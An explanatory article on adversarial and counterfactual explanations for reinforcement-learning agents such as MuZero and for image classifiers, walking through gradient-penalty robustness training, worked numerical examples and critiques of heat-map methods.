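# Adversarial explanations for reinforcement-learning agents: what would have to change to alter a decision

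## Planning agents and counterfactual questions

An adversarial explanation shows a person what would have had to be different for an AI agent to choose another action. A program takes the situation in which the agent acted, alters it slightly until the agent prefers a different action, and displays the altered version. *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality* (Woods, Grushin and colleagues, 2024) presents such explanations for agents that learn by trial and error and plan ahead with a model they have learned. What the explanations can reveal depends a good deal on how such an agent chooses its actions.

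Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its environment, chooses an action and gets a reward, which is a number and often zero. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time, without labels for the correct actions.

A simple example comes from the Atari game Beamrider, in which the player's ship moves left and right across a grid of lines, dodging obstacles and shooting at enemy ships. In one frame, an obstacle approaches from the left, and the agent that Woods and colleagues trained moves right. Its policy, which assigns a probability to each action in a given situation, gives "right" 97% and "left" 3%.

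Behind a preference like this stands an estimate of what each action is worth. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Later rewards usually count for a little less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a discount factor just below 1. With γ at 0.997, a common setting for Atari, a point scored a hundred steps later counts for about 0.74 of a point scored immediately. Moving left in the Beamrider frame risks a collision that would lose the points the ship could still have earned, so "left" has the lower Q-value. The gap between the Q-values describes how much reward depends on the choice, whereas a policy of 97% to 3% describes how strongly the agent favors one action.

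### How MuZero arrives at a move

Some agents go straight from the screen to an action, while others search ahead. AlphaZero searches ahead in chess and Go, but it needs a simulator that already contains the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, an agent from the AI company DeepMind that searches ahead without being given the rules, using a model of the game that it learns from play. In the Atari game Beamrider, MuZero averaged about 455,000 points, against about 17,000 for the human baseline.

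Suppose MuZero faces the obstacle on the left. A first network, the representation function h, turns what the agent has seen so far into a latent state, an internal numerical summary:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

For Atari games, the input consists of the last 32 colour frames, at 96 by 96 pixels, and the 32 actions that led to them, about 1.2 million numbers in total. The actions are needed because an Atari action does not always visibly change the screen. The latent state is a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell, or 9,216 in total.

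The dynamics function g rolls the summary forward. It receives a latent state and a candidate action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state:

r¹, s¹ = g(s⁰, "right")

Feeding s¹ back in with another action yields s², and this repeats for as many steps as the search requires. The game does not advance during the search, and the agent does not generate future frames. From any latent state, the prediction function f computes a policy and a value, p, v = f(s), where the value is the total reward the agent expects from that point on.

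Tree search uses these functions to compare sequences of actions. Each simulation starts at s⁰ and walks down the tree of sequences tried so far. At the end of the path it adds one new latent state, with a single call to g and to f. It then carries the predicted rewards and the final value back up the path and updates the average return of every action on it. At each branching point the walk follows the action with the highest score:

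Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average return found so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P is the probability that the policy gives the action. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has taken the action from this point, N(s) is the sum of those counts over all actions, and c stays close to 1.25 in searches of this size. The search therefore tries actions with high policy probability early, but the bonus for an action shrinks as its visits increase, and further visits then depend on its returns. Sequences that begin with "left" repeatedly lead to low predicted returns, so most visits go to "right". After 50 simulations, MuZero samples its move using the visit counts of the possible first actions.

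The search contributes more in some games than in others. In Go, MuZero kept improving with far longer searches than it had trained with. In Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even with a single one, which amounts to following the policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the network has absorbed the benefits of search. If so, an explanation that probes only the network's outputs probably covers most of what decides an Atari move, but less of what decides a move in Go.

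### Why the latent state need not contain a picture

MuZero trains on segments of real games. It unrolls its model for five steps using the actions the agent took, and at each step it penalises differences between predicted and observed reward, between predicted value and the return that followed, and between the predicted policy and the one tree search produced. No term in the loss compares the latent state with the screen, so the latent state can omit the colour of an enemy ship if the colour never affects reward. Earlier agents with learned models often had to predict future frames, or keep enough information to redraw them, so they used much of their capacity on details irrelevant to play.

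The drawback is that nobody can look at s³ and see where the model has put the obstacle. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) tried to make latent states visible by training MuZero on two board games and three Atari games together with a decoder, a network that turns latent states back into observations. In the board games the decoded stones were mostly accurate, but in the Atari games small moving objects blurred, like the ghosts in Ms. Pacman, or vanished, like the ball in Breakout. The pictures got worse the further the model rolled forward, especially beyond the five steps used in training.

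The Breakout agent was probably still tracking the ball, even though the decoded picture left it out. The agent averaged 359 points, not far below the 383 of an agent trained without a decoder, and it is hard to see how it could do that without following the ball in some form. The ball probably covers so few pixels that omitting it added little to the decoder's error. Since a decoded picture can leave out the object a decision depends on, there is reason to look for explanations that start from the decision.

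### Learning from two hours of play

MuZero also needs a lot of training data. The main Atari version used 20 billion frames per game, and a more data-efficient variant used 200 million. EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) built on top of MuZero in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, needs only 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play. Woods and colleagues compare these 100,000 data points with "200 million or more" for MuZero. But each step spans four frames, so EfficientZero uses 400,000 frames, 500 times fewer than the data-efficient variant.

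Most of the improvement came from also training the dynamics function to predict the latent state that the representation function computes once the next real frame arrives. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step, whereas a reward provides only one.

Ye and colleagues made two further changes. EfficientZero predicts the sum of rewards over several steps instead of each reward separately, because the exact timing of a reward can be hard to predict. In Pong, for example, it is easier to predict that the ball will slip past a motionless paddle than to predict the frame in which it will. EfficientZero also relies on fewer of the rewards from old recorded games, because an earlier, weaker policy produced them, and estimates the rest with a new search under the current policy.

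On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, EfficientZero reached a mean of 194% of human performance and a median of 109%, compared with 56% and 23% for MuZero with the same amount of data. Without the extra target for the dynamics function, EfficientZero's mean fell to 88%. Beamrider is not among the 26 games, so the results don't show how little data would be enough for that game. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extends the method to continuous control.

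Ye and colleagues also ran a decoder test on their trained, frozen networks. The decoder could redraw the current screen well whether or not training had included the extra target, but after the model had rolled forward, only the version trained with the target gave recognisable pictures. So a latent state may well retain much of the screen even though MuZero's training does not require it, and what it retains depends on the details of that training.

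### The nearest situation with a different answer

One way to explain why an agent moved right and not left is to show a similar situation in which it would have moved left. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) describe the general question as how to change an input x, for which a model made decision y, so that the model makes decision y′ instead. Their standard example is a person who wants to know what to change in their next loan application after an AI system rejected the last one.

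For an agent, let s be the actual situation, a the action it took, and a′ the action the questioner has in mind. The counterfactual state s′ is the situation closest to s in which the policy π prefers a′ to a:

s′ = the x that minimises d(s, x), subject to π(a′ | x) > π(a | x)

"State" here means the input the agent receives, the frames on the screen, not the latent state. The function d measures distance. Strictly speaking, the minimum lies on the decision boundary, where the agent is indifferent between the two actions, so a practical method must step slightly past it. With more than two actions, satisfying the condition doesn't guarantee that the agent would choose the alternative action. In a frame where it prefers "left" to "right", it may still prefer going straight to both.

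The choice of d largely determines which change the definition selects. A common choice is the root-mean-squared error (RMSE), which is 0 for no change and 1 for a change from all black to all white. In a single greyscale frame of 96 by 96 pixels, removing a white obstacle of 10 by 10 pixels from a black background gives an RMSE of about 0.10. Shifting every pixel by 1% of the brightness range gives 0.01, and nobody would notice it. If both changes make the agent go left, the definition selects the second because its RMSE is lower, though it is useless to a person as an explanation.

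Inputs of that second sort are adversarial examples, which are altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network's output changes. An attacker wants the alteration to escape notice. The attacker's problem and the explainer's are almost the same mathematically, but they differ in what the smallest change looks like to a person. Woods and colleagues therefore first train the network to resist small manipulations, and only then search for a change that shifts its decision. They hope that once invisible changes are ruled out, or at least made harder, the smallest remaining change will be one a person can recognise, such as an obstacle that has moved. Walt Woods had developed this approach with other colleagues for image classifiers in 2019.

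A saliency map is a more familiar way to explain a decision about an image. It is a heat map over the frame that marks the regions to which the output is most sensitive. One technique blurs one patch at a time across the frame and measures how far the policy or the value shifts. Another traces the gradient of the chosen action's output back to the pixels. A good saliency map for the Beamrider frame would highlight the obstacle, but it wouldn't show what the agent would do if the obstacle were on the other side or gone. A counterfactual state pairs a specific change to the frame with a specific alternative action. This also makes it easier to check, because one can feed the altered frame to the agent and see what it does.

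Few researchers have taken this route with reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers, with a 2024 cutoff, and 54 of them explain a single action by the features of the state.

| How the method explains an action | Works in Saulières |
|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 32 |
| General-purpose tools that estimate each feature's contribution (SHAP, LIME) | 15 |
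| Counterfactual states | 5 |
| Other | 2 |

Three of the five train a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. A fourth uses a list of predefined changes, and the last searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the counterfactual state. The five do not include the paper by Woods and colleagues, although it falls within the cutoff year, so the count is better read as a lower bound. Even so, saliency maps outnumber counterfactual states by about six to one.

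Gajcin and Dusparic attribute the scarcity partly to the nature of reinforcement learning. A classifier's decision depends on one input, whereas an agent acts within a sequence and may have goals and plans that the current frame does not show. They therefore argue that the definition used for classifiers cannot be applied unchanged. This objection is weaker for a game like Beamrider, where the agent pursues only survival and points, than for a taxi agent with several passengers to serve. Generating a situation that makes sense is also difficult. Saulières reproduces a Ms. Pacman frame, generated with a method by Olson and colleagues, that is meant to explain when the agent would move left instead of right, but Ms. Pacman is missing from the frame.

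### Questions the user did not think to ask

Woods and colleagues want to use counterfactual states in an "intelligent decision tool". A conventional decision support tool lets users query the available data repeatedly until they feel well enough informed to decide, so it can only help with factors they already have in mind. The proposed tool starts with an agent that has learned to make the decision itself. The agent recommends an action, and the tool then shows what would have changed the recommendation, whether or not the user had thought to ask. Although the agent could also run on its own, the stated aim is to support human decisions as fully as possible, particularly those made over hours or days.

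The proposal assumes that a factor matters in the situation if altering it shifts the agent's decision. But the agent may have picked up an accidental habit in training, in which case the user has learned something about the agent rather than the world. In one Beamrider frame, the alteration touched the sector number in the game's status display, which Woods and colleagues count as an "unknown unknown" that the method uncovered. This would be useful to a developer, but someone who has to decide where to steer could wrongly conclude that the sector number is a reason to go left.

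The Air Force Research Laboratory funded the work. Some of the examples are set in a simulation framework called AFSIM and are not public. The published evidence that the tool is useful consists of case studies from Beamrider. Woods and colleagues left trials with people to future research.

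## Turning attacks on image classifiers into explanations

Walt Woods first tried adversarial explanations on image classifiers, networks that assign a picture a probability for each class on a fixed list. Classifiers are an easier case than agents because people can usually say what the right answer is. But it is not obvious how an attack that leaves a picture looking the same could explain anything.

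### One search, two purposes

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions, such as rejected loan applicants. To find one, a program keeps the trained model f fixed and searches for the input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

As before, y′ is the desired output and d measures distance. The program raises the weight λ step by step until the model's output is close enough to y′. DeepFool, a standard attack on image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted class. Wachter and colleagues call the result "a counterfactual by a different name".

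Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two coincide. Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, f(x) = w·x + b, and the score has to move by m. The smallest change in Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squares) is then

δ = (m / ‖w‖²) · w

so every input moves in proportion to its weight. With suitable settings, the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed returns this same δ, and so do DeepFool and another standard attack, by Carlini and Wagner. Deep networks are not weighted sums, so for them the result holds only as far as a weighted sum approximates the network near the input.

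### A worked example with invented numbers

Take the Beamrider frame with the obstacle on the left, and suppose that a simple formula gives the agent's preference for "right" over "left":

margin = 3 × obstacle nearness − 0.5 × sector − 1.05

The agent goes right when the margin is positive. With nearness at 0.8 and sector at 0.3, the margin is 2.4 − 0.15 − 1.05 = 1.2. Lowering nearness by 0.4 takes away 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and brings the agent to its decision boundary. A person can make sense of this. The agent goes right because the obstacle is close, and if the obstacle were half as near it would be indifferent. (The exact minimum from the formula above is almost the same: it lowers nearness by 0.39 and raises the sector by 0.06.)

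We now add 10,000 background pixels, each with a weight of 0.06, and measure each from its present value so that the margin stays at 1.2. Darkening every pixel by 0.002 lowers the margin by 10,000 × 0.06 × 0.002 = 1.2, which brings it to zero. The Euclidean size of this change is √10,000 × 0.002 = 0.2, half that of moving the obstacle, and nobody would see it. The smallest change that brings the margin to zero combines the two, but the pixels account for 80% of the drop in margin and nearness falls by only 0.08.

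If the pixel weights are cut to 0.003, each pixel has to change by 0.04 to bring the margin to zero. Changing only the pixels then requires a change of size 4.0, ten times the size needed when only the obstacle moves. The smallest change is again almost entirely an increase in the obstacle's distance. Only the agent has changed, not the search or the distance measure.

### What separates an explanation from an attack

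Wachter and colleagues saw two differences between counterfactuals and attacks. The first is how distance is measured. Attacks tend to spread small changes over many variables, whereas a person needs to hear about only a few. They therefore suggested adding up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that variable typically varies. Even without the division, this rules out the pixel route in the example, where the changes add up to 10,000 × 0.002 = 20, compared with 0.4 for the obstacle. The second difference is that the images produced by attacks seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a possible world. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals could not yet reliably explain decisions about images.

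Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both answers. Changing few variables is not enough, because attackers have fooled classifiers on most pictures by changing a single, plainly visible pixel. If one background pixel in the example had a weight of 4, minimizing the sum of absolute changes would select that pixel, since the sum would be 0.3, compared with 0.4 for the obstacle. The user would learn that a dot determines where the ship goes. Altered pictures can also occur in the real world, since some still fool classifiers after someone prints and photographs them. Browne and Swift think the difference lies in what the inputs mean. Income, for example, means something to a loan applicant, unlike the redness of one pixel. They think a useful explanation of an image classifier would have to refer to meaningful units inside the network, such as one that responds to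 hubcaps, but they doubt that researchers can find such units consistently.

The theory of Pawelczyk and colleagues also weakens the appeal to possible worlds. Some counterfactual methods search only among the outputs of a generative model to keep the result realistic, but some attacks do this too. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the two methods have the same objective if they use the same generative model and can change any variable.

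Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by whether the model's new answer is right. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, or it would be useless to an attacker, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly. No picture can fool a perfect classifier of handwritten digits, for example, so it has no adversarial examples. But it still has counterfactuals, because for any 3 there is a nearest picture that it labels 9, and that picture will look like a 9.

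A smaller difference, he adds, is that a counterfactual must be the closest input with another outcome, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close. Suppose a rejected applicant is shown an accepted version of her application with a higher salary and a different gender. If the higher salary alone would have been enough, she will wrongly suspect that gender played a part.

Freiesleben also disputes that explanations can be distinguished from attacks by whether they change something meaningful. Researchers have attacked loan models whose inputs are all meaningful by changing variables that experts consider irrelevant. Others have produced apparently sensible counterfactual pictures without finding any meaningful units inside the network.

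His criterion sorts the two changes in the Beamrider example the way most people would. Going left is a mistake after the pixel change, because the obstacle is still close on the left, but it may be fine after the obstacle has moved away. However, the criterion requires knowing the correct move, and game frames aren't labeled with it. The criterion also leaves out faithfulness, which is how well the explanation matches what changes the decision. The pixel change is perfectly faithful, because this agent would turn left. It is a poor explanation because the agent has a bad policy that depends on thousands of faint signals.

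If so, a better distance will only help so much. Freiesleben suspects this as well. An adversarial example can look almost identical to the original, so any sensible distance will count it as close, and he thinks part of the trouble is that networks have not learned the concepts people use. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, had already acted on a similar diagnosis. They kept the Euclidean distance and changed the network. (Other methods leave the classifier alone and use an image generator, such as a diffusion model, to keep the altered picture realistic.)

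### Training the network to resist small changes

A classifier computes a score yᵢ for each class. A softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total to get probabilities, so modest changes in the scores have large effects on the probabilities. With 1,000 classes, a score of 10 for one class and 0 for the rest gives that class a probability of 95.7%. If its score falls to 3.8 while another class's score rises to 6.2, its probability drops to 2.9% and the other's rises to 32.1%.

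Woods and colleagues start from a rough bound on how far an attack can move a score:

average |Δyᵢ| ≲ N × average |Δxⱼ| × average |∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ|

N is the number of values in the picture, Δxⱼ is the change to one of them, and ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ is the rate at which the score responds to that value. The formula assumes that the network is nearly linear between the original and changed pictures, and that the size of the change to a value is unrelated to how sensitive the network is to that value. An attacker will break the second assumption by concentrating changes where the network is most sensitive, so the limit the formula gives is not guaranteed. It did hold in one check, on an ordinary classifier with 150,528 input values. The formula implied that successful attacks would move the scores of the true class and the new class by less than 50.7 in total, and the measured average was 26.1.

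The attacker controls Δxⱼ, so training has to work on the rate of response. The gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss:

penalty = (ψ / N) · Σⱼ |∂yᵥ/∂xⱼ|²

The program draws one class v at random, computes how that class's score responds to every value in the picture, and sums the squares of these responses. This sum is the penalty, and ψ sets its strength. Penalising all 1,000 classes would take 1,000 extra backward passes through the network per picture, but one random class is enough. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, drawing one, two, four or eight classes gave accuracies between 84.5% and 85.0% and almost the same robustness.

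In the Beamrider example the rates of response are the weights, so the penalty is proportional to the sum of their squares. That sum is 45.25, of which the pixels contribute 36 and the obstacle 9. Training can remove most of the penalty by shrinking the pixel weights, and will do so readily if the pixels do little to predict the right move. But the penalty does not favour the inputs that people consider relevant. If the faint pixels help to predict the right move, training will shrink their weights only under a strong penalty, and accuracy will probably suffer.

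The penalty also calls for a different activation function, the function each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Training against slopes works better if the slope changes gradually. Woods and colleagues replaced the corner with a curve:

f(x) = 0 for x < 0; x² for 0 ≤ x < 0.5; x − 0.25 above that

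With the same strong penalty, this change raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.5% to 78.0% and made the network slightly more robust.

Even with the penalty, a network can respond weakly at every training picture but change abruptly right beside one. For their most robust CIFAR-10 network, Woods and colleagues therefore combined the penalty with adversarial training, which attacks the network as it learns and teaches it to give the altered pictures their original labels. Altered pictures from near the decision boundary made up half of each training batch.

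### From the smallest change to a change of fixed size

Once the network is trained, a program attacks it in 450 steps. At each step, if the altered picture still gets the right label, the program moves the picture in the direction that lowers the probability of the right class fastest. Otherwise, it shrinks the alteration. The picture crosses back and forth over the decision boundary, and the program keeps the smallest alteration that changed the label. Attacks often combine the two goals, changing the label and keeping the alteration small, in a single weighted sum. Alternating between the goals balances them automatically, and Woods and colleagues report that it found smaller alterations.

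This attack can measure robustness, but the alterations it finds make poor explanations, even when the network has been trained for robustness. Against the most robust CIFAR-10 network, the largest alterations were visible, but most others were not.

Woods and colleagues therefore changed the rule for explanations. The user picks a class, and the program raises that class's probability until the alteration exceeds a size limit ρ. It then shrinks the alteration and repeats the process. The result is an alteration of roughly fixed size that raises the chosen class's probability as far as the program can. In the published examples, ρ is mostly between 0.075 and 0.15 in RMSE, whereas a change of 0.01 is practically invisible on CIFAR-10.

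For a weighted sum, the two rules produce the same picture at different strengths, because the change of size ρ with the largest effect, δ = ρ · w/‖w‖, points in the same direction as the smallest change that flips the decision. Robustness training is therefore still essential under the new rule. Without it, in the version of the example with heavy pixel weights, a larger ρ would only produce stronger static. In a deep network, the direction can change as ρ grows. When Woods and colleagues increased ρ from 0 to 0.2 on one picture, features appeared at some values of ρ that were absent at smaller ones.

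The finished explanation is not a counterfactual in Freiesleben's sense. It usually changes the picture well beyond the nearest one with another label, and it doesn't have to change the label, because the user can also ask for more of the class the network already chose. His warning about gender in the loan application also applies, since part of the visible change may have been unnecessary.

In one published example, a program altered a picture of a round sandwich toward different requested classes. For "donut", it made a hole along a wrinkle in the bun. For "sandwich", the correct class, it exposed some of the filling and the beginnings of lettuce. For "horse", it added legs and turned a textured patch into a saddle. Changes this large partly show what the network associates with the requested class, so the last picture is not good evidence that the network nearly classified the sandwich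 as a horse. The viewer has to judge how much of each change bears on the original decision.

### How much accuracy the robustness cost

To compare networks, Woods and colleagues introduced the accuracy-robustness area. Picture a curve that gives a network's accuracy when an attacker may alter each picture by up to a certain RMSE. It starts at the ordinary accuracy and falls as the limit rises. The measure is the area between this curve and the accuracy of a naive classifier, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. If the curve is close to a straight line, the area is about

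½ × S × (A − N)

where A is the accuracy on unaltered pictures, N the naive accuracy, and S the RMSE at which the network does no better than the naive classifier. For the network that produced the CIFAR-10 explanations, this gives ½ × 0.07 × (0.684 − 0.10) = 0.0204, and the measured area was 0.0197.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Accuracy-robustness area |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 0.0013 |
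| Adversarial training only | 87.4% | 0.0107 |
| Gradient penalty only | 68.7% | 0.0151 |
| Both (used for the explanations) | 68.4% | 0.0197 |

The network behind the explanations makes about four times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the ordinary one. A weak penalty costs nothing, and one setting tripled the area to 0.0039 with accuracy at 92.4%. But the pictures only become legible at the expensive end. With a penalty that left accuracy at 84.5%, many alterations still looked like random noise, and they looked like deliberate changes to the object only with a penalty strong enough to bring accuracy down to 56.5%. (Those figures are for networks with the usual activation function.)

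On ImageNet, a benchmark with more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the best area was 0.0053, at an accuracy of 42.2%. An ordinary network of the same design had an area of 0.0004 and an accuracy of 65.6%. Woods and colleagues put the previous best area at 0.0022, which makes theirs 2.4 times as large. However, the earlier figure came from randomized smoothing, a method that can guarantee that no attack below a certain size will succeed. The 0.0053 figure rests on the smallest changes that one particular attack could find. A better attack would lower it, so the true advantage is probably less than 2.4 times.

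The same caution applies to the CIFAR-10 results. Woods and colleagues tested the networks only with attacks that follow the gradient. Training that penalises gradients could make a network look robust just by making its gradients less useful to such attacks. They noticed a related effect in their own results, where some networks with the usual activation function may have looked more robust than they were because the function's corners made their gradients harder to follow.

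### Robust classification in 2025 and 2026

Later test standards address this weakness. The accepted test is now AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), a study of robustness testing, reports that AutoAttack's creators used it to re-examine more than 50 defended models and often found that earlier tests had overestimated accuracy under attack by more than ten percentage points.

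RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on its most common test, which lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 out of 255. The top model in that ranking is a WideResNet-94-16 (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, 2026), a far larger network than the one Woods and colleagues used. Adversarial training is still the standard defence, and it still tends to lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, according to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025).

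Robustness also still drops quickly as attacks get larger. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47% to 11% across four increasing attack sizes.

Leaderboards and the accuracy-robustness area measure different things. RobustBench fixes the size of the attack, and its Euclidean test on CIFAR-10 allows a distance of 0.5, which corresponds to an RMSE of 0.009. In the results of Woods and colleagues, the network used for the explanations overtook the adversarially trained one only at an RMSE of about 0.01, so it would gain little or nothing on such a leaderboard. Explanations need larger changes, because people have to be able to see them. A high place on a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a network would produce legible explanations.

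### Reading the altered pictures

Some of the published explanations are easy to follow. In one CIFAR-10 example, the network mistook a truck for a car. To raise the probability of "truck", the program opened a gap between the cab and the trailer, and the probability rose sharply. An ImageNet network similarly mistook a trailer truck for a tow truck when the two parts were not clearly separated. A developer could respond by adding training photographs in which the gap is hidden.

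An explanation can also reveal that a network relies on a shortcut in the data. When the program altered pictures to make the ImageNet networks more likely to classify them as a great white shark, it added water more than anything else. Water is a large, visible feature, so robustness training does not stop the networks from relying on it. Woods and colleagues suspect that too few other classes in the dataset have pictures with a lot of water.

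Other interpretations are more doubtful. For a picture of a cat that the network had labelled correctly, the explanation for "cat" made the body blacker and almost erased the face. Woods and colleagues infer that the face had counted against "cat", perhaps because it was too small for the network to recognise. They may be right, but darkening the whole animal may also have been an efficient way to raise the probability of "cat", with the loss of the face as a side effect. The published commentary relies on looking at the pictures. Putting the original face back into the altered picture and checking the probability would help to distinguish these possibilities.

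In a side experiment, Woods and colleagues attacked a robust CIFAR-10 network until a wrong class led the next most likely class by 50 percentage points. Two annotators judged that 1,331 of the 2,731 altered pictures still showed the original object. So in about half the cases, the network confidently changed its answer although the annotators still saw the original object, which makes those pictures adversarial examples by Freiesleben's definition. The share might be lower for the network used for the main explanations, which came from a later stage of the work and was more robust.

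The two annotators gave the same verdict on 72 of the 106 pictures they both saw (68%). Freiesleben's distinction depends on whether the new label is correct, which is often a matter of opinion for pictures this small.

Woods and colleagues also added the "unchanged" pictures to the training data with their original labels and retrained the network. The accuracy-robustness area rose by about 3%, from 0.0129 to 0.0133.

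To rank whole networks by the quality of their explanations, they suggest a second area, which measures how large a change must be before the true class is no more likely than a random guess. For one picture, they compared explanations of ten classes from all four networks in the table, and judged those from the network with the highest second area to be the most convincing for seven classes. This is encouraging, but it is only one picture and the researchers were the judges. They say the question needs a study with other people.

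### The chest X-ray comparison

Woods and colleagues also argue that adversarial explanations are more reliable than heat maps. Their main example uses a Japanese dataset of 247 chest X-rays, 154 of which contain a lung nodule, a small shadow that can indicate cancer. They trained a network to propose five possible locations per X-ray, and it came within 2.5 centimetres of the nodule in 66% of cases.

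They explained one of its decisions with two popular methods. LIME divides the picture into segments, hides various combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model to the effects. Grad-CAM highlights the regions whose activity in a late layer of the network contributes most to the chosen class. LIME's result made little sense to them, but Grad-CAM highlighted the high-contrast border of the nodule, which seemed reasonable.

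Woods and colleagues then attacked the same network. An invisible change to the image completely altered the network's output, but the changed pixels did not match the regions that either method had marked. The researchers argue that an adversarial example should mainly change the regions that a reliable heat map highlights. They conclude that neither method reliably shows what drives the network's output, because both approximate a highly non-linear network with a linear one.

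The invented Beamrider formula shows why this does not follow. With the pixel weights at 0.06, hiding the obstacle reduces its nearness to zero, so the margin falls by 2.4 and the agent turns left. If hiding a patch of 100 background pixels darkens each of them by 0.01, the margin falls by only 0.06. A heat map made by hiding regions will therefore correctly highlight the obstacle, while the smallest attack will mostly change the background. They disagree because hiding a region measures how much the decision depends on what is there now, while an attack measures how small a change is enough to alter the output. Neither contains an error, and non-linearity cannot be the cause because the formula is exactly linear.

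The mismatch does show one weakness of the heat maps. Someone who sees only the highlighted nodule will not suspect that faint changes elsewhere can reverse the result, which is important to know about a medical system. But the X-ray network in this comparison had no robustness training, and Woods and colleagues themselves consider attacks on such networks to be poor explanations. It is therefore odd to judge a heat map by whether it matches such an attack.

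Grad-CAM and the alterations often disagreed on robust networks as well. In the cat example, Grad-CAM produced nearly the same heat map for "cat" and "truck", whereas the adversarial explanation for "truck" added a truck to the picture. The adversarial explanation is clearly more informative here, but the heat map may still be right about the parts it marks. Testing this would require altering the marked region and other regions of the same size by equal amounts, and comparing how much the network's output changes.

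## Building adversarial explanations for a MuZero-style agent

An image classifier produces one set of scores per picture, whereas a MuZero-style agent produces a policy and expected rewards for the current frame and again for every latent state its tree search reaches. Woods and colleagues therefore had to choose which of these outputs should resist small changes to the screen before they could apply the classifier method to such an agent. In their 2024 paper, they keep the method's two stages, a gradient penalty during training and a search for an altered picture afterwards, but change the details of both.

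### A penalty that reaches into predicted futures

For each training example, the program randomly draws a rollout time, which is how many steps ahead the model looks, and a single output from either the policy or the Q-values. For instance, it might draw the Q-value of "left" three steps ahead. It then computes how strongly this output responds to each input value and adds a function of these responses to the training loss.

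Call the input x and the chosen output y. If the rollout time is zero, the path from x to y runs only through the first latent state. If it is three, the path also runs through the dynamics function three times, and by the chain rule the gradient is a product of the responses along the way:

∂y/∂x = ∂y/∂s³ · ∂s³/∂s² · ∂s²/∂s¹ · ∂s¹/∂s⁰ · ∂s⁰/∂x

This product can grow quickly. If each pass through the dynamics function multiplied a disturbance by 1.5, the disturbance would be 3.4 times as large after three steps and 7.6 times as large after five. A faint flicker on the screen could therefore barely change the agent's current policy but greatly change the future it predicts, and tree search would use that prediction to choose an action. A penalty on the current outputs alone would not prevent this.

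Atari has 18 possible actions, so an agent with one policy output and one Q-value per action has 36 outputs. MuZero usually unrolls five steps, so these outputs can be read at six time steps, including the present, for a total of 216 gradients per example. As with the classifiers, the program computes only one gradient at a time and covers all of them over many examples.

If the penalty uses MuZero's usual training segments, it acts directly only on futures that follow the actions the agent took. This hardly matters for the current frame, where the program can draw the output of any action. It matters more for predictions that follow an action the agent rejected, such as a collision after moving left, because the agent's resistance to small changes there depends on how well the training generalises.

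### Putting rewards and probabilities on one scale

Unlike a classifier's scores, an agent's outputs are of different kinds. A Q-value can run to thousands of points, while a probability never exceeds 1. Suppose an internal feature u responds to a certain pixel at a rate of 0.01, and the agent computes a policy score as 2u and a Q-value as 2,000u. The policy score then responds to the pixel at a rate of 0.02 and the Q-value at a rate of 20. A penalty on the squared rates would weight the Q-value a million times as heavily as the policy score. Training would mostly make the Q-values less sensitive and leave the policy about as fragile as before.

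Woods and colleagues therefore divide each gradient by the scale of the output layer's weights. In the example, dividing by 2 and by 2,000 gives 0.01 in both cases. The penalty then measures how sensitive an output is relative to its usual size, which is what matters for comparing actions. It no longer limits how many points a Q-value can shift when a pixel changes.

The division could also let training shrink the gradient without changing the agent's behavior. If u became half as responsive and the output weights doubled, the agent would act the same, but the divided gradient would be half as large. Woods and colleagues detach part of the formula, so training treats that part as a fixed number. This presumably stops training from favoring such changes, because enlarging the divisor no longer lowers the loss.

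The next correction concerns second derivatives. Ordinary training uses the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The penalty already contains a derivative, so training has to calculate how that derivative changes with each weight, and the results can differ greatly between layers. Take a network with two weights, y = w₂ · w₁ · x, where w₁ is 0.001 and w₂ is 1,000. Its response to x is w₂ · w₁ = 1, which looks harmless. But this response changes at a rate of 1,000 as w₁ changes and only 0.001 as w₂ changes, so the penalty's gradient would be a million times as large for the first weight as for the second.

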